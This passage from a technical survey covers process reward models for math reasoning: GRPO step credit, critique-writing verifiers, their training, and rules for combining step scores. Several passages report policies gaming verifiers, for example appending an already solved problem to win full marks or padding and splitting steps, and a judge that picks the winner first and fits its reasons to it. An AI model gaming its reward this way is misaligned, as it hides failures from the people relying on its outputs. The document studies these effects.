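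The choice of reference model can greatly affect how well the score works. One controlled test used a small model trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. The score selected a successful attempt for every puzzle when the reference was the exact model from which training started, but it beat random choice by only 4.1 points when the reference was an earlier version of that model. Developers often don't release the exact model from which reinforcement learning started, so many users would have to use an earlier version.

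### Step-level credit inside GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning method that uses no explicit step rewards. The policy writes a group of solutions to a problem. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the solution gets that score. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that this is equivalent to training with Monte Carlo step rewards whenever solutions in a group begin with the same tokens.

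Suppose four solutions to the worked example have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the first three start with an identical step 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The scores of the three solutions that share step 1 add up to +1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which pushes the step's probability down. If step 1 instead has its own reward, equal to the success rate of the solutions that contain it, that reward is 1/3 and the step's score is (1/3 − 1/2)/0.5 = −1/3, which also adds up to −1 over the three copies.

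The proof assumes that the loss weights all tokens equally and that the policy makes one update per batch. The shared text has to match token for token. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six, 99.8% of the groups had some overlap, but a few shared opening words were enough to count. Once a solution differs from all the others, its remaining tokens get only the final-answer score. In the example, GRPO gives the sign error and the substitution the same score if no other solution contains either. GRPO also doesn't produce a model that can score new solutions.

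Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in how GRPO weights shared steps. The update makes Step 1 less likely even though it is correct and led to a right answer, and the three copies triple the effect. They demonstrate the problem with a small model that chooses paths through a tree, where the best path shares its first move with bad ones. In one setting, the model trained with GRPO found the best path early in training and then completely stopped choosing it.

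The λ-GRPO variant divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it, so step 1 gets −1/3 instead of −1. In the same tree setting, the policy trained with λ-GRPO took the best path 75% of the time by the end. On five mathematics benchmarks, with two models and two training settings, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. In theory, though, dividing by the count means that the update no longer follows the average reward exactly, because common openings do affect more of the policy's solutions.

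## Verifiers that write a critique before judging

A generative PRM writes out a check of a step before it gives a verdict, so it can do its arithmetic in the text, and a person can read why it rejected the step. A classifier has to check the step within one pass through its layers, and an implicit PRM only compares how likely two models are to write it.

### From critique to score

The survey by Zheng and colleagues divides the process into two stages, thinking and judging. The model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes a critique and finishes with a verdict. For step 2 of the worked example, it might write:

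> Step 2 subtracts 7x + 6y = 49 from 8x + 6y = 50. The y terms cancel, and 8x − 7x leaves x. On the right-hand side, 50 − 49 = 1, so x should be 1. The solution has x = −1, which is a sign error. Is the step correct? No.

The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible verdicts:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If these are 0.03 and 0.95, the score is 0.03. A classifier that uses the tokens "+" and "−" is scored with the same formula, but it doesn't write a critique before its verdict.

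The critique tends to make the score extreme. Once the critique has concluded that x should be 1, the verifier is almost certain to answer "no". If the critique had wrongly confirmed x = −1, "yes" would have been almost certain. The score therefore depends on the conclusion of this one critique and doesn't show how easily another critique might have reached a different one. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *Process Reward Models That Think* that such scores cluster near 0 and 1.

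Sampling several critiques gives a more graded score. Suppose a verifier identifies the sign error in seven of eight critiques and scores the step 0.03 each time, but misses it in the eighth and scores the step 0.96. The average is 0.15, and a majority vote also rejects the step.

Some generative PRMs check one step at a time. Others, including Khalifa and colleagues' ThinkPRM, write one long critique with a verdict on every step. To score a complete solution with ThinkPRM, a program adds the question "Is the solution correct?" to the end of the critique and applies the formula to ThinkPRM's reply.

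### Fine-tuning on filtered critiques

The easiest way to get a critique is to prompt an existing model for one. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with open reasoning models and found it unreliable. Changing a few words of the prompt could shift the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Many outputs had no usable verdict because the model started solving the problem itself, ran out of tokens or kept repeating the same line. Accurate critiques from a 14-billion-parameter model were mostly under 3,000 tokens long, while inaccurate ones often ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

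Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with a small amount of fine-tuning. They used a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique if it had a readable verdict for every step, every verdict matched the human label, and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which averaged 1,037 tokens. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU.

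Those critiques cover about 8,100 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 that Khalifa and colleagues used to train a classifier for comparison. The 8,100 excludes the labels they needed to reject other critiques. The base models had also learned to reason at length before this training, so they needed few examples to learn the format and to learn to stop.

ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than classifiers trained on about a hundred times as many labels. In guided search on MATH problems, its 1.5-billion-parameter version beat a classifier built on the same base model by about 5 points. The ProcessBench scores are hard to compare with others in the field because Khalifa and colleagues' F1 seems to measure an easier task, judging whether the whole solution is right rather than finding the first error. They report that random guessing scores 39.1 on the OlympiadBench part,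 far more than guessing the position of the first error could score.

Filtering critiques by their step verdicts was important. In one test, a looser filter checked only whether a critique's last verdict agreed with the correctness of the final answer. It kept 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 from the stricter filter, but the resulting PRM was substantially worse at guiding search. The 65,000 strictly filtered critiques also produced a better PRM than the original 1,000, so the original ThinkPRM could still have improved with more data.

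*R-PRM* (2025), which calls its approach reasoning-driven, is motivated by the same shortage of good step labels. It describes this problem as unsolved even with Monte Carlo labels and LLM judges.

### Critiques that run code

A written critique can contain arithmetic mistakes. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model write a short Python script for each step as well as an analysis. A program runs the script and adds the output to the text before the model gives its verdict. For step 2 of the worked example, the script could compute 50 − 49 and print 1.

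Running code helps only if the script tests the right thing. A script that substituted x = −1 and y = 29/3 into the first equation would show that they satisfy it, and the model might accept the solution.

Zhao and colleagues labelled their training steps by relative progress, which is the policy's success rate after a step divided by its success rate before it. They estimated both rates by sampling completions and counted a step as correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. The table shows this rule applied to steps from the worked example.

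| Step | Success rate before | After | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: double the first equation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | correct |
| 2: subtract, with the sign error | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | wrong |
| The same sign error, with a policy that always checks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | correct |

An ordinary hard label would mark the step with the sign error as correct under either policy. The ratio marks it as incorrect under the weaker policy, but not under the one that checks its work. The estimates need more samples on hard problems, so Zhao and colleagues drew 128 completions per step when the policy solved a problem less than 10% of the time, and 32 when it solved it at least 90% of the time.

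QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote the analyses and scripts. Zhao and colleagues dropped every solution in which an LLM judge's verdict on any step differed from the relative-progress label. This removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 examples, all based on problems from MATH.

The relative labels raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench F1 from 73.2 to 75.2. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered the score to 72.3, probably because the ratio for a correct step that leaves the success rate unchanged falls slightly below 1 about half the time by chance. Zhao and colleagues compared the cut-offs on ProcessBench itself, so some of the two-point gain may come from tuning the cut-off to that benchmark.

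The next table shows how much each part of the critique contributes. The scores are for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a vote over eight critiques in every row except the first.

| What the model writes before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| A script, which a program runs | 69.6 |
| An analysis | 78.8 |
| An analysis and a script that nobody runs | 79.9 |
| An analysis and a script, which a program runs | 80.5 |

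Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. Running code adds little, perhaps because the base model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, already does this level of arithmetic well without code.

With a single critique, this model scores 75.2, slightly above the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier trained on about 15 times as many examples. Unlike a classifier's scores, the critiques can also serve as feedback to the policy. When Zhao and colleagues gave the policy critiques of its rejected steps, its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose as it revised its solutions over several rounds.

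### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate another model's critiques. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques and gets a reward when they lead to the right verdict.

Xiong and colleagues trained their StepWiser judge with GRPO. Each training item contains a problem, the earlier steps and one new step. The judge writes four critiques of the new step, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the step's Monte Carlo label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the rewarded critiques more likely. A critique's reasoning affects the reward only by changing the verdict.

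The best 7-billion-parameter version reached 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same labels. Those labels came from Setlur and colleagues' effective reward, which combines value and progress. The next table, which uses labels based on the ratio of success rates, separates the effect of writing a critique from the effect of reinforcement learning.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
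|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Critique and verdict, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the smaller model's gain, while writing a critique adds another 12.6 points for the larger model. A model presumably has to reason fairly well before writing a critique improves its verdicts.

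Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on a fixed set of filtered critiques, much as Khalifa and colleagues did, and it scored only 23.1. They conclude that such training is not enough. But GenPRM reached 57.3 at the same size by imitation alone. GenPRM and ThinkPRM both started from models that could already reason at length and were trained to imitate a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, whereas StepWiser started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The starting model may determine whether imitation works, although none of these experiments tests its effect separately.

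Reinforcement learning was sensitive to the balance of labels. Xiong and colleagues trained the judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. When they left the share of correct steps at 56.5%, the larger model scored 47.9 instead of 60.5 because it drifted towards accepting every step.

They then used the judge to guide a policy. After each step, the judge either accepted the step or made the policy rewrite it, up to five times. This raised the larger policy's accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 73.3% to 79.0%. The classifier trained on the same labels raised it to 76.7%, so the judge led by 2.3 points in solving problems, compared with 25 points in finding errors.

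*RL Tango* (2025) drops the step labels and trains the verifier alongside the policy. The verifier writes a verdict on every step and then an overall verdict. Its reward depends only on the overall verdict and on following the format. The policy's reward combines the correctness of its final answer with the verifier's step verdicts. The policy gets three updates for each update of the verifier.

Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject everything. Giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution, correct or incorrect, fixed this. With this change, the policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with final answers only.

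The *RL Tango* verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. Xiong and colleagues see their own verifier's score of 61.9 as evidence that a judge learns much more from step labels than from final outcomes, though the two projects also used different starting models and data. A verifier can still learn something about steps from final outcomes. *RL Tango* includes a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, in which a program can check every step. The verifier's step verdicts became more accurate during training even though only its overall verdict was rewarded. Its progress soon stalled when the researchers froze the policy, presumably because it saw no new kinds of solution.

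In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve problems and to write a critique and a verdict after each of its steps. They first fine-tuned it on about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the critiques if the last verdict matched the correctness of the answer. The model's accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 48.4%.

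The model still judged its own work leniently, accepting 89.8% of its right answers but rejecting only 42.6% of its wrong ones. Turning off the critiques at test time left its accuracy unchanged at 48.5%, so writing them didn't help it avoid or repair mistakes. Xu and colleagues also report an F1 of 67.4% on individual steps, but GPT-5-mini, rather than people, labeled the steps for that test.

### Training without reference answers

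All of these methods need human labels or an answer key at some stage. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) replaced both with repeated checking. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times, and labeled each step by majority vote. For each solution, they kept one critique whose verdicts matched the vote on every step. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 such examples.

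To test the labels, the researchers annotated 788 steps themselves without seeing the votes. The voted labels matched theirs on 89% of the steps, while labels from a single check matched on 76%.

PRMs trained on labels chosen by voting scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while those trained on labels from a checking model that was shown the right answer scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that a model shown the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is correct and to reject sound steps when it is wrong.

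Three versions of the verifier were trained on the voted labels. One gives only a final verdict, another gives a verdict on each step, and the third writes a critique before each step's verdict. Each version's final verdict also served as the only reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The last column gives the policy's average accuracy on a MATH subset and two years of AIME.

| What the verifier writes | ProcessBench F1 | Policy's accuracy |
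|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | – | 33.5 |
| Verdict on each step | 67.5 | 34.0 |
| Critique and verdict on each step | 65.7 | 41.1 |
| Answer key in place of a verifier | – | 38.0 |

Writing critiques slightly lowered the ProcessBench score but gave by far the best reward. One possible reason is that ProcessBench uses a fixed set of solutions, while a policy in training keeps shifting its solutions towards whatever the verifier accepts. A verifier that has to work through each step may be harder to exploit.

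The size of this advantage is uncertain. In the paper's main results, the same three benchmarks average 45.1% with critiques, 42.1% with step verdicts and 42.4% with the answer key. The gap between the two step-level versions is 3 points there instead of 7, and a single AIME problem changes these averages by more than a point.

Writing critiques raised GenPRM's ProcessBench score by at least 15 points but lowered ScalePRM's by 1.8. The verifiers in Rahman and colleagues' study started from a model without training in long reasoning, which they list as a limitation. StepWiser's starting model also lacked that training, but reinforcement learning improved its critiques. Critiques seem to help on ProcessBench when the verifier already reasons well or has been trained to judge through reinforcement learning. Imitation alone may not be enough for a model without long-reasoning training.

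The policies also learned to exploit the critiques. Without strict format rules, a policy learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its solution. The verifier judged the added problem and gave full marks, while the policy's test accuracy fell almost to zero. Including the share of correct steps in the reward led the policy to split simple operations into many trivial steps, while dividing each step's credit by the number of steps led it to put its whole solution into one step.

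### What more checking buys

A classifier gives a solution the same scores on every run, but a generative PRM can use more computation, either by taking a vote over several critiques or by writing a longer one. The table compares ProcessBench F1 scores from a single critique with those from a vote over eight.

| Verifier | One critique | Eight critiques | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3 | 63.4 | 6.1 |
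| GenPRM, 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 | 5.3 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 | 5.0 |
| StepWiser, 7 billion, effective-reward labels | 61.9 | 64.1 | 2.2 |
| StepWiser, 7 billion, ratio labels | 60.5 | 61.8 | 1.3 |

StepWiser may gain little from voting because reinforcement learning made its critiques too similar, and voting doesn't help when the verdicts always agree. Xiong and colleagues mention that early in their experiments the judge often gave the same verdict in all four of its attempts, which stalled training until they adjusted the algorithm. They suggest a different reason for the small gains, which is that a verdict has only two possible values, so voting has less noise to remove than it does among the many possible answers to a math problem. But GenPRM's verdicts are also yes or no, and its gains are more than twice as large.

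Voting reduces only random mistakes. If each critique of a step independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the model tends to get a step wrong, so that each critique has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Adding votes helps little once most of the remaining errors are on steps the model tends to get wrong.

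Khalifa and colleagues lengthened critiques by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" when the model finished, which made it review its critique. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, ThinkPRM kept improving as it wrote more, while a prompted judge with the same base model got worse after 16,000 tokens. For the same total number of tokens, several separate critiques worked about as well as one long critique, or slightly better.

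Verifying a solution by writing critiques takes far more compute than using a classifier. Writing a token takes a model about as much arithmetic as reading one. For a 700-token solution, one critique of ThinkPRM's average training length multiplies the compute by 2.5, and eight critiques multiply it by about 13. The delay grows even more, because the model writes its critique one token at a time.

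The computation used to write critiques could instead go into sampling more solutions. Zhao and colleagues compared the two options on AMC 2023, a set of American math competition problems. A plain majority vote over more solutions was more accurate when computation was limited, but using more of it for GenPRM's critiques gave better results when plenty was available.

### Prompted reasoning models

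A general model can also act as the verifier with only a prompt and no special training. The next table gives the ProcessBench F1 scores that *RL Tango*, Zhao and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues report for such models.

| Prompted model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.7 |
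| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 |

At both sizes, the Qwen model specialised in mathematics is much worse at checking solutions than the general one, so a model that is good at solving problems may still be poor at checking solutions. The two models that reason at length before answering score over 20 points higher than the rest, although QwQ-32B has less than half as many parameters as the largest Qwen and Llama models in the table.

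QwQ-32B, which also wrote GenPRM's training critiques, scores 83.7, compared with 82.6 for GenPRM-32B with eight votes. At 32 billion parameters, the special training mostly reproduced an ability that QwQ-32B already had when prompted. The main benefit of the training is that it brings a model with 7 billion parameters within about three points of QwQ-32B.

The reasoning models in the table are from 2024 and early 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores don't show what a prompted model can do now.

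### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critique of the worked example might reject step 2 because "the solution should have eliminated x first". The verdict is right but the reason is wrong, since eliminating y is also valid. This critique would still earn the full reward in StepWiser. Anyone who used the critique to repair the solution would change the method and might leave the sign error in place.

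A verifier's verdict can also be more lenient than its critique. In one example from Khalifa and colleagues, a prompted 14-billion-parameter model raised doubts about several steps of a geometry solution and then wrongly accepted it. Khalifa and colleagues also found that once a critique has called one step incorrect, the model is more likely to reject later steps, whatever they contain.

Filtering or rewarding critiques based on their verdicts for every step makes them less likely to succeed by luck, because they have to get many verdicts right in a row. This may be why ThinkPRM did better with the stricter filter. But Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that spurious critiques may have passed even that filter, since it compares only the verdicts and ignores the reasons for them.

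A verifier's critique can describe problems that don't exist, and one remedy is to check the critique. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier for complete mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. It adds a second stage, called meta-verification, that checks the verifier's critique, and reports that this substantially reduced the number of invented problems. The verifier grades whole proofs, so the result may not apply directly to scores for single steps.

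Having a model revise its own critiques does not always improve the PRM trained on them. Rahman and colleagues had the same model criticise and rewrite a critique already chosen by a vote on the final verdict. Training on the rewritten critiques raised the score from 66.6 to 66.9 for PRMs that gave only step verdicts, but lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 for PRMs that wrote critiques. A model may repeat its misunderstandings when it reviews its own work.

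*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a related kind of model, which lists criteria, compares two chatbot responses on each one and then picks the better response. The table gives the model's accuracy on the final choice and on the separate criteria, measured against judgments derived from human feedback.

| Training | Final choice | Separate criteria |
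|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the final choice | 74.9 | 54.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning with checks on the criteria | 76.7 | 65.8 |

Rewarding only the final choice improved the model's choices but worsened the reasons it gave for them, because the model had learned to pick a winner first and then adjust its judgments on the criteria to match.

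To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate small model to compare two responses on a single criterion. The small model receives neither the final choice nor the other criteria, so they cannot influence its judgment. The main model earns part of its reward when its judgments match the small model's. They also used high-quality lists of criteria during training to improve the main model's own lists. Even with those lists, accuracy on the separate criteria was only 56.5% without the small model's checks.

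The accuracy figures for the criteria depend on another language model, which turned the human feedback into reference judgments and did the scoring. The experiment also covers general preferences rather than mathematics. But RL Tango and Stepwise Think-Critique have the same gap, since they reward the last verdict and leave the earlier ones unchecked. The equivalent fix for a step verifier would be to test each claim in a critique separately, such as "50 − 49 = 1", using a checker that has no access to the verdict. GenPRM's scripts already do this for some calculations, though the same model selects what to test.

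## Combining step scores into one score

Before a program can use a PRM's step scores, it has to turn them into one number for the whole solution, a verdict on each step, or, in reinforcement learning, credit for each step.

### The common rules

For a solution with step scores r₁, …, r_T, the usual rules are

- product: r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T
- minimum: the lowest of the scores
- mean: (r₁ + … + r_T) / T
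- last step: r_T

Multiplying the step scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, provided each score is the probability that its step is correct if all earlier steps are. CRM learns to output these conditional probabilities. Taking the minimum assumes that one bad step spoils a solution, however good the others are. Taking the mean assumes that good steps can make up for bad ones, and the last-step rule assumes that the final score already takes the earlier steps into account.

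| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps, an early one at 0.10 and the rest at 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Worked example: 0.97, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The product favours short solutions. This is reasonable if every step really has a 5% chance of being wrong, since ten steps give more chances for an error than three, but it is a bias if the longer solution just splits the same reasoning into smaller steps. The mean has the opposite weakness, and ranks the flawed solution in the third row above a three-step solution that scores 0.85 throughout.

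*Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers PRMs for problems with images, uses the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product. This gives 0.95 for both clean solutions and 0.76 for the flawed one. But a bad step counts for less as solutions get longer. In a 100-step solution, a single step at 0.10 lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.93.

### Experiments where the rule hardly matters

Lightman and colleagues compared the product of the step scores with their minimum, counting neutral steps as either good or bad. When neutral steps counted as good, selecting solutions by the product gave a right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, and selecting by the minimum gave 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The best and worst variants differed by four problems. The researchers kept the product but noted that it is slightly biased against longer solutions.

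Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared all four rules on questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. The differences were marginal, with the minimum slightly ahead, which matches earlier results for *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for the same range of subjects. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly ahead of the minimum but kept the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. Scoring a solution by its best step did badly.

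The mean does better than one might expect, possibly because an error often lowers the scores of later steps too, as in the worked example. The mean then falls further than it would if only one step scored low.

### Why value scores need a different rule

Zhang and colleagues found larger differences when they compared PRMs trained on different labels. The table gives the PRMs' best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks. Majority voting scored 66.2%.

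| Training labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, hard, 860,000 examples | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Monte Carlo, hard, 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Monte Carlo, soft, 3 million | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| LLM judge, 860,000 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Human, PRM800K | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

The last-step rule is best for all four sets of Monte Carlo labels and worst for the human labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Monte Carlo labels measuring value, which means each score already accounts for the rest of the solution. Multiplying such scores counts the same uncertainty several times.

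Suppose two solutions to one problem have step values of 0.75, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.20, 0.60, 0.95. The second takes a route that the policy usually fails to complete, but by the end both are equally likely to be right. The products are 0.64 and 0.11, and the minimums are 0.75 and 0.20, so both rules give the second solution a lower score for a difficulty it has already overcome. Using only the last value gives both solutions the same score of 0.95.

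When each score measures only whether that step is correct, the last step may be valid even though an earlier one was not. A PRM trained on PRM800K also gets no training on scoring steps after the first error.

The apparent conflict between choosing solutions and finding errors, discussed earlier, also depends partly on how the step scores are combined. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores, as they did for their main results, the PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo labels chose solutions better than the PRMs trained on human or judge labels, the reverse of the order on ProcessBench. When they used the lowest step score instead, it did worse than both.

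The evidence for using the last score with Monte Carlo PRMs is weaker than it appears in the table. Zhang and colleagues also tested three PRMs that other teams had trained with Math-Shepherd's method, and for each one the product or the minimum beat the last score. When a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions, the three rules scored within 0.2 points of each other for Zhang and colleagues' own Math-Shepherd PRM. For one of the other teams' PRMs, the last score did 2.8 points worse than the product, mostly because of a 16-point gap on one multiple-choice benchmark.

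Comparing models with the same rule can also favour one of them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last step's score for every PRM and reports a slightly higher average for its own model than for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 1.5 points lower with the last-step rule than with the product of the step scores.

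### Errors add up over long solutions

The minimum has no length bias when every step gets the same score, but real scores are noisy, so in practice it also penalizes long solutions. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, it will do so at least once in 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 87% of correct 100-step ones.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the size and correlation of a PRM's errors, the expected squared error in the log of its solution score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The corresponding bound for an ORM does not depend on length.

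Their experiments support this only in part. PRMs became less accurate than ORMs at judging long solutions. But across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and gain over majority voting was close to zero (−0.06) for a classifier PRM and −0.61 for generative PRMs. Generative PRMs give one overall verdict after a critique, and filtering had removed many long solutions from their training data, so a rule for combining scores cannot be the whole cause.

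### Weighting votes by score

Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, regardless of how many others reach the same answer. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. *SCAN* (2025) tried this with the minimum and the last step score as weights, and this worked better than taking the solution with the highest minimum.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, use Bayes' rule to work out what the weights should be. Suppose the solutions contain m different answers. The policy gives the right one with probability q and is equally likely to give any of the others. A solution with score p should then add this weight to its answer:

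w = log [P(p | right) / P(p | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term compares how often the PRM gives the score p to right and to wrong solutions. The second depends on how reliable the policy is. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and every vote has equal weight, which is majority voting as long as q is above 1/m.

The weight can be negative, so, unlike in ordinary weighted voting, a low-scoring solution counts as evidence against its answer. Suppose three solutions to the worked example answer x = −1 and score 0.35 each, while one answers x = 1 and scores 0.90. A simple approximation to the formula uses w = logit(p) − logit(b), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)] and b is the score at which a vote has zero weight.

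| Rule | Total for x = −1 | Total for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 1 |
| Scores as weights | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Logit weights, b = 0.5 | −1.86 | +2.20 |

Only voting with the logit weights gives the right answer. Kuang and colleagues tested this version on 35 pairings of five policies with seven PRMs, using problems with known answers to set b separately for each pairing. On average, it outperformed ordinary weighted voting using 37.1% of the computation on problems from the MATH training set and 21.3% on a 500-problem test subset.

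The best weights varied a lot between pairings, so a developer would need to calibrate them on solved problems similar to the ones the system will face. Here the calibration and test problems came from the same dataset. The derivation also treats solutions as independent, but solutions from one policy often repeat the same mistake.

Other methods give step scores a smaller role or none. *PRISM* (2026) has its verifier judge the final answer separately from the steps. It ranks solutions by that verdict and breaks ties by the share of correct steps, counting neutral steps as half. Zhang and colleagues also prompted language models to compare solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. In three of four tests, the tournament selected solutions better than ranking them by the share of steps the same model had marked correct.

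*The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read a set of solutions and work out a final answer. The model beat majority voting, while choosing or weighting solutions with the AceMath reward models often did worse than it. The AceMath models score whole solutions, so this isn't a direct test of PRMs. They did help when the policy was weaker, which fits Kuang and colleagues' formula, since votes are less informative when the policy is unreliable.

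### From scores to a first error

Choosing the cut-off for finding the first error involves a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. The next table shows this for the worked example, where the step scores are 0.97, 0.10 and 0.06.

| Cut-off | First error reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | missed |
| 0.08 | step 3 | too late |
| 0.50 | step 2 | right |
| 0.98 | step 1 | false alarm |

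Raising the cut-off can only lower accuracy on correct solutions. On flawed solutions, accuracy first rises, as the program catches more errors, and then falls, as it stops at a sound step before reaching the real error. *FreePRM* (2025) reports this pattern, and both its error accuracy and its F1 score drop sharply once the cut-off is too high. Its best cut-off was 0.9, so 0.5 is not always a sensible default.

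A fixed cut-off works poorly for value scores. If the steps in a hard problem have values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, a cut-off of 0.5 flags step 1, although the big drop comes at step 3. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* therefore also tries flagging steps based on the change in score from the previous step. It chooses the method and cut-off separately for each model.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adjusts the scores before applying the cut-off. Its PRM outputs a mean score μ and a number κ that is higher when the model is more certain. The adjusted score is

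μ − 0.5 × √[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)].

A step with a mean of 0.80 gets a score of 0.75 if κ is 15 and 0.66 if κ is 1, because a lower κ means more uncertainty. With a cut-off of 0.7, the program would flag the step only in the second case.

### Summing rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, because the step may have made them possible. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this sum is the main reason policies learn to exploit PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of these rewards instead.

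A nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number illustrates the difference. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the first error is in step 5. The table shows six of the steps. PURE uses a slightly smoothed minimum, so the last two columns differ.

| Step | PRM reward | Credit by summing | Credit by exact minimum | Credit by smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
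| 3: planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4: correct calculation | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5: first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 7: lowest reward | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 9: final step | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and the steps that attempt a solution less likely, including the correct calculation in step 4. The policy learns to plan without solving anything. Summing also rewards padding the response with unnecessary steps.

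With the exact minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. Extra good steps no longer raise the total. PURE approximates this by multiplying each reward rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then summing as usual. A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward. The table's last column uses T = 1, while the training runs used 0.1, which is much closer to the exact minimum.

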